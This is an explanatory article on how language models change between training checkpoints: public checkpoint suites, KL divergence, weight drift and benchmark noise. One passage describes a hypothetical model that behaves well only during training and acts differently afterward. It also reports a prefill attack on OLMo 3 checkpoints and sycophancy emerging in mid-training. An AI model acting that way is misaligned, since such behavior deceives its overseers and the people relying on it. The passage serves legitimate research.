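# How language models change behavior between training checkpoints while the loss barely moves

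## Checkpoints, training loss and the public model suites

Training dynamics are the changes a neural network goes through during training. Large language models are convenient for studying them because some developers publish copies of a model saved throughout training. Each copy is a checkpoint, and a published set of checkpoints from one or more training runs is a checkpoint suite. A researcher can give two checkpoints from the same run the same prompts to see how the training between them changed the model's behavior. Some of the differences are large even though the training loss, the number developers watch to judge progress, has hardly moved.

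### The loss and what an average hides

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, works out which direction to move each weight to make those tokens more probable, and shifts every weight slightly that way. An algorithm called the optimizer sets the size of each shift. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so one step covered 2,097,152 tokens. Their runs lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

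The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training loss is the average loss over all the tokens in a batch.

An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, which for 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. The loss falls quickly at first because early improvements, such as learning to expect "the" more often than "zoologist", help on nearly every token. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) compared small language models with n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the same few words in a corpus. Trott's *How a model got its weights* recounts that the language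 models' predictions looked most like plain word frequencies around step 1,000, then like two-word, three-word, four-word and five-word counts in turn. Longer patterns are rarer, so each one a model learns helps on fewer tokens. Many developers also lower the learning rate, the factor that scales every weight update, as the run goes on. Some loss always remains, because no amount of training makes a writer's next word certain. The loss curve therefore drops steeply, then bends into the long, nearly flat slope of late training.

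A model can improve greatly at one ability while its mean loss barely changes. Suppose an ability matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats. Their probability rises twentyfold, say from 4% to 80%, which anyone using the model for that purpose would notice, but the mean loss falls by only 0.0003 nats. If we assume, for illustration, that the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the mean over a Pythia-sized batch varies by about 0.002 nats from one step to the next. That variation is seven times the fall in mean loss, and probably larger in practice, because tokens from the same document resemble one another.

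Testing both checkpoints on the same text removes most of that variation, but the mean still doesn't show which tokens' losses changed. If a second, equally common ability gets worse by 3 nats, it cancels the first one's gain and the mean stays the same. Ordinary web text also contains few conversations in which a user bullies an assistant into changing its answer, so how a model responds in them barely affects the loss.

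AI safety researchers care about this gap because they want to know whether a model tends to flatter, deceive, or give way to an attacker. Developers can forecast the final loss of a run from scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating loss to model size and computing budget. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the challenge is to extend these forecasts to safety-relevant behavior. If small weight changes late in training often change behavior, one of these tendencies could shift while the loss stays nearly flat, and nobody watching the loss would notice. In the most worrying version, which remains a hypothesis, a model behaves well only because it is in training and would act differently once it took training to be over. Such a model could make the same predictions on the training text as a sincerely well-behaved one, so the two would have the same loss. Evidence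 of a milder change comes from Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, who gave identical further training to two checkpoints of the OLMo 3 model, one from 4.5 trillion tokens into pretraining and one from 4.9 trillion. They then attacked both models by writing the opening words of their replies. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. Wen and colleagues had picked the pair for its contrast on other tests, so the gap is probably wider than a random pair would show.

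### The suites

Most developers publish only the finished model, so research on training dynamics relies on a few public suites. The standard one is Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Its designers trained every model on the same text in the same order, and their public data loader reproduces the exact batch for each step. A researcher who finds a change between steps 80,000 and 81,000 can therefore examine the 2.1 billion tokens the model saw in between. Pythia also has checkpoints at powers of two during the first few hundred steps. Its limitations are that later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and that a run of 300 billion tokens is short by current standards.

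Pythia originally offered one training run per model, so it was unclear whether a given change was typical of language models or specific to that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five small model sizes. Each run has its own seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and, here, how documents are packed into batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the largest model with extra seeds has 410 million weights, so the question remains open for larger models.

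The Allen Institute for AI released more than 500 checkpoints of its first-generation OLMo models, with tools that show which data the model saw at each step (Groeneveld et al., *OLMo*, 2024). These checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so none show what happens within the first 1,000 steps. The steps are also bigger than Pythia's. By the token counts in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), a step on the 1-billion-weight OLMo 1 model covers about 4.2 million tokens, so neighboring checkpoints are about 4.2 billion tokens apart. For the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the institute released a separate series of early checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this series, with 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000.

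OLMo 3 has the most complete record of training stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on a different, curated mix of 100 billion tokens, then an extension to longer documents, and finally the post-training stages that turn the base model into an assistant. Its developers released intermediate checkpoints from all of these stages, but few from the start of pretraining. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models start to pick up word inflections within roughly the first 100 million tokens, or about 48 steps, and they report that OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints from that phase.

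Apertus, a Swiss project, has the longest run of these suites, at 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss to keep the model from memorizing passages. Its training loss is therefore not the plain average that the other suites report. SmolLM2, from Hugging Face, has a long run but widely spaced checkpoints, the opposite problem from Pythia. The four checkpoints that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used are all at multiples of 125,000 steps, and the earliest comes after 260 billion tokens, nearly as many as Pythia's entire run.

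LLM-jp, a Japanese research project, has the densest record. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, list 1,017 checkpoints for each of four smaller models and 523 for each of three larger ones. (Two of them are the same: the learning rate at the first step was zero, so steps 0 and 1 have identical weights.)

| Suite | Model sizes (weights) | Pretraining length (tokens) | Public checkpoints |
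|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model: step 0, powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, ten seeds each | 300 billion | same schedule as Pythia |
| OLMo 1 | 1 and 7 billion | 3.1 trillion (1 billion) | over 500, every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 32 billion | 3.9 trillion (7 billion) | pretraining to step 928,646 (7 billion), then mid-training |
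| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 trillion (7 billion) | pretraining to step 1,413,814 (7 billion), then 47,684 steps of mid-training and later stages |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | intermediate checkpoints |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | over 10 trillion | steps 125,000 to 5,125,000, far apart |
| LLM-jp | 150 million to 13 billion | 2.1 trillion | steps 0 to 9, then by tens, by hundreds and by thousands |

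Storage explains much of this sparseness. At two bytes per weight, the 523 checkpoints of LLM-jp's 13-billion-weight model fill nearly 14 terabytes. Developers with limited storage usually save often at the start of training and seldom at the end. Chang and colleagues increased the gap between checkpoints linearly, from 100 steps at the start of a million-step run to 25,000 at the end. That gave them 222 checkpoints, with only 27 in the second half. Such a schedule suits the study of early learning but leaves few checkpoints for studying late training.

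A checkpoint's weights are enough to test its behavior, but continuing the training run exactly also requires the optimizer state, the running averages of past updates from which the optimizer computes the next one. Without it, a resumed run starts with a disruption that the original did not have. Wen and colleagues loaded these states for OLMo 3 to see what one more training step would do. Researchers cannot run that experiment cleanly from a repository that holds only weights.

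### What can move between two checkpoints

There are at least three ways to measure how much a model changed between two checkpoints. Weight displacement is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Loss change is the difference in average loss on some fixed text. Behavior change is the difference in what the model does on a class of inputs. The simplest measure of it is the number of flips, which are test items that the two checkpoints answer differently.

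Between two checkpoints, a model's weights, loss or behavior can change a lot while another of the three changes little. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, can move the weights considerably without changing what the network computes. In the first thousand steps a model learns word frequencies and its loss falls sharply, but van der Wal and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions became non-random only around step 1,000. Late in the LLM-jp runs, Nishida and colleagues consider the weight changes between neighboring checkpoints small enough to justify a linear approximation, yet the model's answers to many individual questions keep switching between right and wrong. Such a switch can mean little, because a very small change is enough to cause it when two answers nearly tie. A result from Wen and colleagues is harder to dismiss. In the 32-billion-weight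 OLMo 3, accuracy on one set of easy sums collapsed and recovered within 40 billion tokens, while the pretraining loss and the scores on ten common datasets stayed smooth.

A model's internal representations can also keep changing after the loss levels off. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about the input the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 keeps in its representations. The amount rises early in pretraining. At about the time the loss levels off, the model begins a slow compression, discarding information that does not help prediction.

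### Drift and changes of data

Two checkpoints can differ because the model kept learning from the same kind of text, which is called drift, or because the text changed. In drift, the developers shuffle a fixed mix of documents, so every stretch of the run is a random sample of the same material. Any changes come from continued learning, the random order of the documents, and the optimizer. Wen and colleagues deliberately studied only drift, leaving out OLMo 3's mid-training and long-document stages.

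The second case occurs at a stage boundary. OLMo 3's mid-training mix has extra code, mathematics and question answering, plus instructions and worked reasoning that prepare the model for post-training. It amounts to less than 2% of the tokens the model has already seen, but a short stage can change behavior a lot. *How2Everything* (2026) reports OLMo 2's scores on a benchmark built from how-to procedures on the web. The 7-billion-weight model scored 4.7 at step 93,000 and 10.4 at the end of pretraining, nine tenths of the run later. After mid-training it scored 22.3.

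Some boundaries between training phases are sharper than others. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training data drawn half from the old pretraining mix and half from a new corpus. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss team continued pretraining its older models, adding images and audio to the text. The Pythia models trained on deduplicated text have an unusual boundary. That text runs out after 207 billion tokens, so from about step 99,000 onward the models train on documents for the second time.

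Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from late Pythia checkpoints, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This lowered gender bias on the benchmark they were targeting. Because they kept the rest of the run the same, they could attribute the difference to the data.

An ordinary stage boundary does not allow that inference. The loss is measured on different texts before and after the boundary, so it can jump with no change in the model. Other things also tend to change at the same time. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) combined the new mid-training data with a decaying learning rate. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the two results, so the merged model did not come from a single sequence of training steps. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language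 Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found that the smaller OLMo 3 became much readier to yield to a user's opinion within 2,000 steps of the switch to mid-training. They say that they can locate such changes in training but cannot isolate the ingredient that caused them.

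## Measuring how far a model moved between two checkpoints

Weight displacement and loss change are easy to compute. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions takes more work, but it comes closer to measuring a change in behavior.

### Weights, loss and predictions

Write W(s) and W(t) for all the weights of a model at steps s and t, each strung out in one long list. Relative displacement is the weight displacement divided by the length of the first list, which is called the weight norm:

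relative displacement = ‖W(t) − W(s)‖ / ‖W(s)‖

Displacement, the length of the difference between two checkpoints' weights, can be computed from the weight files without running the model on any text. But it treats every direction of change alike, so a change that ruins the model's grammar can have the same length as one that leaves every prediction as it was. Displacement also cannot compare models of different sizes, and it means little for models trained from different seeds, because neurons with similar functions may be in different positions.

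In symbols, the loss change over M tokens of text is as follows, where p_s and p_t are the probabilities the two checkpoints gave to each token that actually came next:

loss change = −(1/M) × Σ [log p_t − log p_s]

KL divergence avoids the canceling of gains and losses that can hide a change in the average loss. For one context, it is a sum over every token y in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p_s(y) × log [p_s(y) / p_t(y)]

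It is never negative and is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities, so changes in different places cannot cancel out.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used an estimate that needs only one number per passage. They took 10,000 passages from the Pile, the public text collection on which the Pythia models trained, and recorded the log-probability each model gives to each passage. This list of 10,000 numbers is the model's log-likelihood vector. They then centered the vectors twice, subtracting each model's average over the passages and each passage's average over the models. If q_i and q_j are the centered vectors of two models and N is the number of passages, then

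KL ≈ ‖q_i − q_j‖² / 2N

For a pair of models, centering removes the average change in log-probability, which is the loss change apart from its sign and units. The KL estimate is half the variance of the differences between the two models' log-probabilities across the 10,000 passages. If training made half the passages more probable and the other half less probable by the same amount, the loss would stay the same and the KL estimate would rise. The estimate can still miss changes within a passage, where a gain on one sentence may offset a loss on the next.

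The passages average 972 bytes, and Kishino and colleagues divide the KL by that length to report it in bits per byte. In English text, a byte is usually one character. For comparison, they estimate the unpredictability of the passages at about 0.71 bits per byte.

### How large the differences are

Kishino and colleagues measured Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differ by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training and by about 0.01 to 0.05 late in training. In the 410-million-weight model, the difference is 0.069 at step 10,000, 0.053 at step 50,000 and 0.023 at step 100,000. These figures exclude the warmup, the first 1,430 steps, when the learning rate climbs to its peak and most gaps between checkpoints exceed 10 bits per byte.

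The same method works for any set of language models, so differences between late checkpoints can be measured on the same scale as other differences between models. In the table, quantization means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory.

| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia, 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
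| Pythia 410M, final checkpoints of different seeds | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base model | 0.40 |
| Popular models before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Pythia, final checkpoints of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Popular models before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same family | 0.95 |
| Two random models | 2.2 |

By this measure, 1,000 late steps change a Pythia model about a tenth as much as a different seed does. Rounding a popular model's weights to 8 bits changes it about forty times as much. The gap between Pythia sizes ranges from 0.15 (the models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights) to 1.7 (the smallest and largest). Some fine-tuned models move much further than the median, which raises the mean for fine-tuning to 1.5.

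These distances also help catch faulty checkpoints. Two of the nine runs of the 410-million-weight model with extra seeds ended unusually far from the others. Both had loss spikes, and Kishino and colleagues dropped them. They also dropped the 1-billion-weight model's checkpoint at step 116,000, whose weights are abnormally far from those of both its neighbors. They suspect an error in saving it. Anyone who compared that checkpoint only with the one before it might have reported a sudden change in the model.

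The distance between seeds changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, computed the token-by-token KL divergence over the whole vocabulary between five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. For about the first 16 steps, all the models predict nearly uniform probabilities and the distance between them hardly changes. From step 16 to step 256 they become much more alike as they all learn word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverge, because each starts to use context in its own way. After that they slowly converge, with larger models converging faster. The smallest models end up about as far apart as they started.

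The loss falls almost without interruption throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs get better at predicting the text while becoming less like one another. They converge later, but unevenly. Seeds come to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they finish further apart than they were at random initialization. The sample was small, at 4,662 tokens, and included seed 3, one of the two runs of the 410-million-weight model that Kishino and colleagues discarded, so the figures for that size may overstate the normal gap.

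### Weights drift while predictions stay close

A standard way to describe random motion is by how the squared distance from the starting point grows with time. In ordinary random motion, known as Brownian motion, it grows in proportion to time, so the exponent on time is 1. A smaller exponent means the motion is held back, and a larger one means it tends to continue in the same direction.

A neural network's weights can keep moving after the network has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues trained five fully trained image-recognition networks for ten more passes through their data. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing as a power of the number of steps. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) had earlier found that, in smaller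 networks, this exponent was above 1 early in training and later dropped below 1.

Kishino and colleagues fitted such exponents to the Pythia models between steps 120,000 and 130,000, once for the weights and once for the KL. The last two columns below show the effect of a tenfold increase in steps, calculated from their exponents.

| Pythia size | Exponent, squared weight distance | Exponent, KL | Growth of squared weight distance | Growth of KL |
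|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3 times | 2.1 times |

In the largest model, the squared weight distance grows by a factor of 10^0.92, or about 8, between 1,000 and 10,000 steps after the start, while the KL grows by a factor of 10^0.33, or about 2. This gap is surprising because the KL grows with the square of the distance for small moves in a fixed direction. If the model had drifted equally in all directions that affect its predictions, the KL should also have grown about eightfold.

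Kishino and colleagues propose that this happens because many different weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. More generally, the weights can move a long way in some directions with almost no effect on the predictions, and a drifting model moves freely along those directions. In their account, a long path through weight space therefore stays within a small region of prediction space.

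Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, defines the leverage of a weight change as the KL it causes divided by the KL from a random change of the same size. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, leverage is 5.0 over the last 1,000 steps of training and 1.1 over the last 8,000. Because the KL is proportional to squared displacement times leverage, these figures also give exponents of about 0.9 for the squared displacement and 0.2 for the KL. Kishino and colleagues found almost exactly the same exponents using a different method, different text and a slightly later stretch of training.

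Shiromani accounts for the falling leverage with a simple model of late training. Near the end of a run, the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and the randomness of the batches keeps moving the weights. The slope soon pulls them back in the steep directions, but they can drift along the flat ones for tens of thousands of steps. Most of the KL between two checkpoints therefore builds up early, and the distance added later is mostly movement along flat directions. This seems a better explanation than swapped neurons, since 8,000 late steps move the weights by only 3% to 6% of their norm. Shiromani's model is incomplete, however, because it predicts Brownian drift, and the displacement measured in OLMo 3 grows more slowly than that.

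Kishino and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. It covers only the Pythia family, and the checkpoints are too sparse to show anything that happens within 1,000 steps. The exponents describe the path the optimizer took during training, and a random change to the weights from the same point might behave differently. The power law also fits the KL less well than it fits the weights, especially in the smallest model. The KL exponent rises steadily with model size, from 0.15 to 0.33, so the predictions of a model with hundreds of billions of weights may not stay as close.

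### Growing and shrinking weights

Much of the late movement in some models is growth in the size of the weights. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million weights. The norm of the weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while their direction settled, with the angle between one checkpoint and the next shrinking toward zero. The weights can keep growing for as long as training lasts, even while the loss converges, which contradicts the common idea that training descends to a fixed point.

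Later models don't all behave this way. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024), by the same first author, repeated the measurement on a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and found that the norm instead fell steadily through pretraining, while a small number of outlier weights grew away from the rest. Merrill lists several possible reasons, including the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer, the size of the model and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

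Pythia lies in between. In *Basic facts about language models during training*, the AI safety company Conjecture plotted the norms of the feed-forward layers, which hold many of a transformer's weights. The norms rise quickly, peak between about steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then decline, though in the largest model tested they mostly level off. Conjecture suspects weight decay is the cause. It raises the possibility that the ordinary weights shrink while the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network and are usually exempt from weight decay, compensate. If so, the weights could move a lot with little change in what the network computes.

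Relative displacement divides by the norm, so when the norm falls, the same absolute step counts as a larger relative move. Distance from initialization is even less reliable as a sign of how much a model has learned. In the smaller Pythia models, the feed-forward layers move closer to their random starting point after the peak, with more than 100,000 steps of training left.

### The learning rate sets late displacement

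How far the weights move late in training depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, show why with a single weight x whose loss is ½dx², where d is the steepness of the valley. Each step applies a noisy gradient with learning rate η:

x(next) = (1 − ηd)x − η × noise

The first term pulls the weight toward its best value, zero, while the second pushes it away. With a constant learning rate, the two balance out and the weight keeps fluctuating with variance ησ²/(d(2 − ηd)), where σ² is the variance of the noise. When ηd is small, halving the learning rate roughly halves this variance. Decaying the learning rate toward zero shrinks the fluctuations but also slows further progress. The experiments are on image generators, but the algebra does not depend on the kind of model.

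Kunin and colleagues derived a similar rule for the length of a single step. In their theory, the average squared step is proportional to η²/(S(1 − β²)), where η is the learning rate, S is the batch size and β is the momentum, the share of the previous step's velocity that carries over into the next. Halving the learning rate should therefore cut the squared step to a quarter, and doubling the batch size should halve it. The rule closely matched the measured step lengths of an image network across many settings. A higher learning rate also makes successive steps partly undo one another, so the network's squared distance grows with a smaller exponent even though each step is longer.

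Shiromani's measurements of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia language model clearly show the effect of the schedule. The model's learning rate falls throughout this stretch. The table gives displacement as a share of the weight norm.

| Steps covered | Starting at step 100,000 | Ending at step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 4,000 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 8,000 | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 16,000 | 7.3% | 4.7% |

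The model moves less than half as far in the last 1,000 steps as in the 1,000 steps after step 100,000. Displacements from different parts of a run are therefore hard to compare without knowing the learning rate. A small displacement near the end may only reflect a lower learning rate.

OLMo 3's run is much longer. The last 814 steps of the 7-billion-weight model's main pretraining stage moved its weights by 2.7% of their norm, the last 10,814 by 7.3% and the last 100,814 by 15.6%. Rounding in the stored files explains less than 1% of the squared distance even for the shortest window. The last million steps moved the weights by 92%, because that window includes the early part of the run, when the learning rate was high.

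Post-training moves the weights far less than pretraining does but still changes a model a lot. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, shifted the weights of the OLMo 3 Instruct model by only 0.09% of their norm. The leverage of that update is about 6,000 by Shiromani's measure. For pretraining windows of 30,000 steps or more, leverage on ordinary prose is close to 1, about the same as for random changes. The effect of a given displacement also depends on when in the run it happens. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a tiny change to the weights at step 2,000 altered the following updates far more than the same change at step 4,000.

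### What a small KL rules out

The KL between late Pythia checkpoints is small and grows slowly. This rules out some important changes in behavior but not others, because the KL, like the loss, is an average over text.

Because KL is never negative, the overall average limits how much the model can have changed on any one kind of input. If that kind makes up a share f of all tokens, its average KL is at most the overall average divided by f. At about four bytes per token, the late Pythia median of 0.011 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 nats per token, so the average KL on inputs that make up half of all text is at most 0.06 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, at most about 17 percentage points of probability could then move from some next tokens to others, on average, which rules out a wholesale change in how the model continues ordinary text.

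For inputs that make up 1% of the text, the same limit is 3 nats. If a model went from choosing one of two answers 95% of the time to choosing it 5% of the time, the KL on that choice would be 2.65 nats. The KL between two ordinary late checkpoints is therefore large enough to include such a reversal on one token in a hundred, although the reversal would account for nearly all of it.

Rarer changes barely affect the KL estimate. The ability in the earlier example, which mattered on one token in 10,000 and improved by 3 nats there, would come up in only about one passage in forty. The improvement adds roughly 0.00016 bits per byte to the estimate under the formula of Kishino and colleagues. That is less than 2% of the late median and less than half the standard error of a single late estimate, which was 0.00042 at step 100,000 of the 410-million-weight model.

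Before computing the KL, Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 passages whose log-probability had jumped the most between neighboring checkpoints, which also makes sudden changes harder to find. The passage that jumped most was a meaningless string of repeated symbols, and removing the 300 gives a stable scale. But a researcher looking for abrupt changes would want to start with those passages.

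Some direct evidence suggests that late change can be concentrated in a few token positions. In OLMo 3 windows of up to 7,814 steps, Shiromani found that 1% of positions carry 57% to 81% of the estimated KL, compared with about 20% for random weight changes. Most of the excess over random changes falls on mathematics and code. Over the last 814 steps, the leverage is 750 on mathematical text and between 4 and 15 on prose. These figures describe a very small step along the path that training took. When Shiromani moved the weights 30% of the way along that path, changes spread over the rest of the text largely masked the concentrated ones. The Pythia model shows no such concentration, with the top 1% of positions carrying 11% of the KL. It's unclear whether the difference comes from the training data, the length of the run or something else.

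The choice of passages is the other weak point. Kishino and colleagues checked that a fresh sample of 10,000 Pile passages gives almost the same KL values (a correlation of 0.99), but they did not try other kinds of text. The Pile resembles the model's training data, so situations that are rare in training text are rare in the measurement too. Kishino and colleagues point out that adding more text from a domain gives the measure more resolution there, but a researcher has to suspect a change in that domain first. Someone who suspects a change in arithmetic, for example, could compute the KL on passages of sums, and would then see changes that vanish in the average over the Pile.

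## Telling a real change from evaluation noise

A researcher who suspects that a model's arithmetic changed between two checkpoints can test both on a set of sums, but nearly any two checkpoints will score differently. The difference means little if it comes from the particular sums chosen, a step where the model happened to score well, a quirk of that training run, or a scoring rule that magnifies small shifts.

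To tell a real change from noise, researchers give both checkpoints the same questions and compare the answers one by one. They test several checkpoints on either side of the suspected change, and repeat the test on runs with other seeds if the suite has them. They also record a continuous score alongside the right-or-wrong one, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

### Counting flips on the same questions

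Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. Between the earlier and the later checkpoint, 60 answers go from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. So 110 answers, or 11%, have changed, while the score has risen by 1 percentage point.

Whether that point means anything depends on its standard error, the typical error that comes from having used these 1,000 questions and not another 1,000 like them. Questions that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If b answers improved and c got worse on a test of n questions, then

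standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If two checkpoints are tested on the same 1,000 questions, and 60 answers change from wrong to right while 50 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 1 point. The standard error of that rise is √109.9 / 1,000, or about 1 point, so the rise is no bigger than its standard error. If each of the 110 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would occur about 39% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the split would have to be at least 66 to 44, a rise of 2.2 points. With the original proportions, the test would need about 4,200 questions to pass.

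Pairing the answers keeps the standard error this low. With only the two total scores, both around 60% accuracy, you would have to treat them as independent and would get a standard error of 2.2 points.

If the model always picks its most probable answer, the later checkpoint really does answer those 110 questions differently, so the flips are not measurement errors. But on many of those questions, the top two answers may have been nearly tied. When the margin between two answers is 0.05 nats, the model gives one about 51% probability and the other about 49%.

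Flips are more informative when they cluster in one type of question. Suppose 40 of the 50 losses, but only 2 of the gains, fall among the 100 questions that contain a negation. Accuracy on those questions has dropped by 38 points, with a standard error of about 5, although the total score went up. A researcher who finds such a cluster by searching through the flips should confirm it on new questions, because a long enough search will turn up some pattern by chance. Searching through checkpoints has the same problem. Pythia has 142 gaps between neighboring checkpoints after step 1,000, and at the 5% threshold about seven of them would look significant on any benchmark by chance.

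### Fluctuations that last to the end of training

The standard error above accounts only for the choice of questions. The choice of checkpoint adds further variation, which Nishida and colleagues measured in the LLM-jp models, which range from 150 million to 13 billion weights. They put four worked examples in each prompt and tested the models on nine kinds of task, including exam questions, logical inference and translation. Scores rose over the whole run, but in every category except translation they fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next until the end of training. Results on individual questions also fluctuated, though on some questions the model settled on one answer.

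Nishida and colleagues define two measures of this instability. For one question, let L(t) be the model's score at checkpoint t. Over m checkpoints, the mean total variation is

MTV = Σ |L(t+1) − L(t)| / (m − 1)

For a question marked 0 or 1, this is the share of checkpoint-to-checkpoint transitions at which the answer flipped. Averaged over all the questions in the example above, it would be 0.11 for that one transition. The instability score compares the model's outputs with each other and ignores the correct answer:

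IS = Σ [1 − similarity of x(t) and x(t+1)] / (m − 1)

Here x(t) is the output at checkpoint t. For short answers, the similarity is 1 if the two outputs match exactly and 0 otherwise, so the instability score also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. If 40 more questions in the example had changed this way, the score would be 0.15.

Nishida and colleagues computed both measures on the last 20% of checkpoints, and neither fell consistently as the models got larger. The three largest models used batches twice as large as the others, so 1,000 steps covered about 4.2 billion tokens for them and 2.1 billion for the rest. This difference could hide a modest tendency for larger models to be steadier. Over the same checkpoints, the largest model's score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 2.1 on exam questions and 0.5 on mathematical reasoning. If the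 fluctuations at two checkpoints are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so a 4-point difference on the multiple-choice questions is ordinary for two late checkpoints of this model.

Other benchmarks are less noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights. For 30 values, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of its score over the final checkpoints divided by the mean score. Anyone can compute this from a public suite of checkpoints without training a model.

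Some benchmarks can be much noisier than others, even for the same model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) tested SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on Portuguese benchmarks at many points in its training. Only three benchmarks, all built from Brazilian exams, had scores that rose reliably with training and a mean score more than four times the standard deviation. Others, including tests of hate-speech detection and tweet sentiment, were extremely volatile. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is a rough guide to noise, because over a long run the standard deviation includes real improvement, which lowers the ratio for benchmarks on which the model learned a lot. Measuring noise only over the final checkpoints, as Heineman and colleagues do, mostly avoids this problem.

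### Averaging neighboring checkpoints

Nishida and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the fluctuations. Checkpoint averaging takes the mean of the weights of the last n checkpoints and tests the resulting model. Ensembling keeps the checkpoints separate and takes a majority vote on each question, which requires a fixed set of answers. With groups of 2 to 20 checkpoints, both methods reduced the mean total variation and the instability score, and larger groups helped more. Averaging raised the 13-billion-weight model's overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.006 to 0.004. Ensembling made the answers to individual questions more stable than averaging did.

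They also explain why averaging should work. Since the score is nearly linear in the weights between neighboring late checkpoints, the averaged model's score is roughly the average of the n separate scores. When the window moves forward by one checkpoint, it loses the oldest score and gains the newest, and the average changes by only

[L(t+1) − L(t−n+1)] / n

Some of the improvement therefore comes from the overlap between windows. With windows of 20, two successive averaged models share 19 checkpoints, so they can hardly differ. Researchers comparing two stages of training should use windows that don't overlap. If the fluctuations are independent, the gap between the two averages then shrinks by a factor of the square root of the window size. On the multiple-choice questions, windows of 20 would reduce the typical gap from about 4 points to 0.9.

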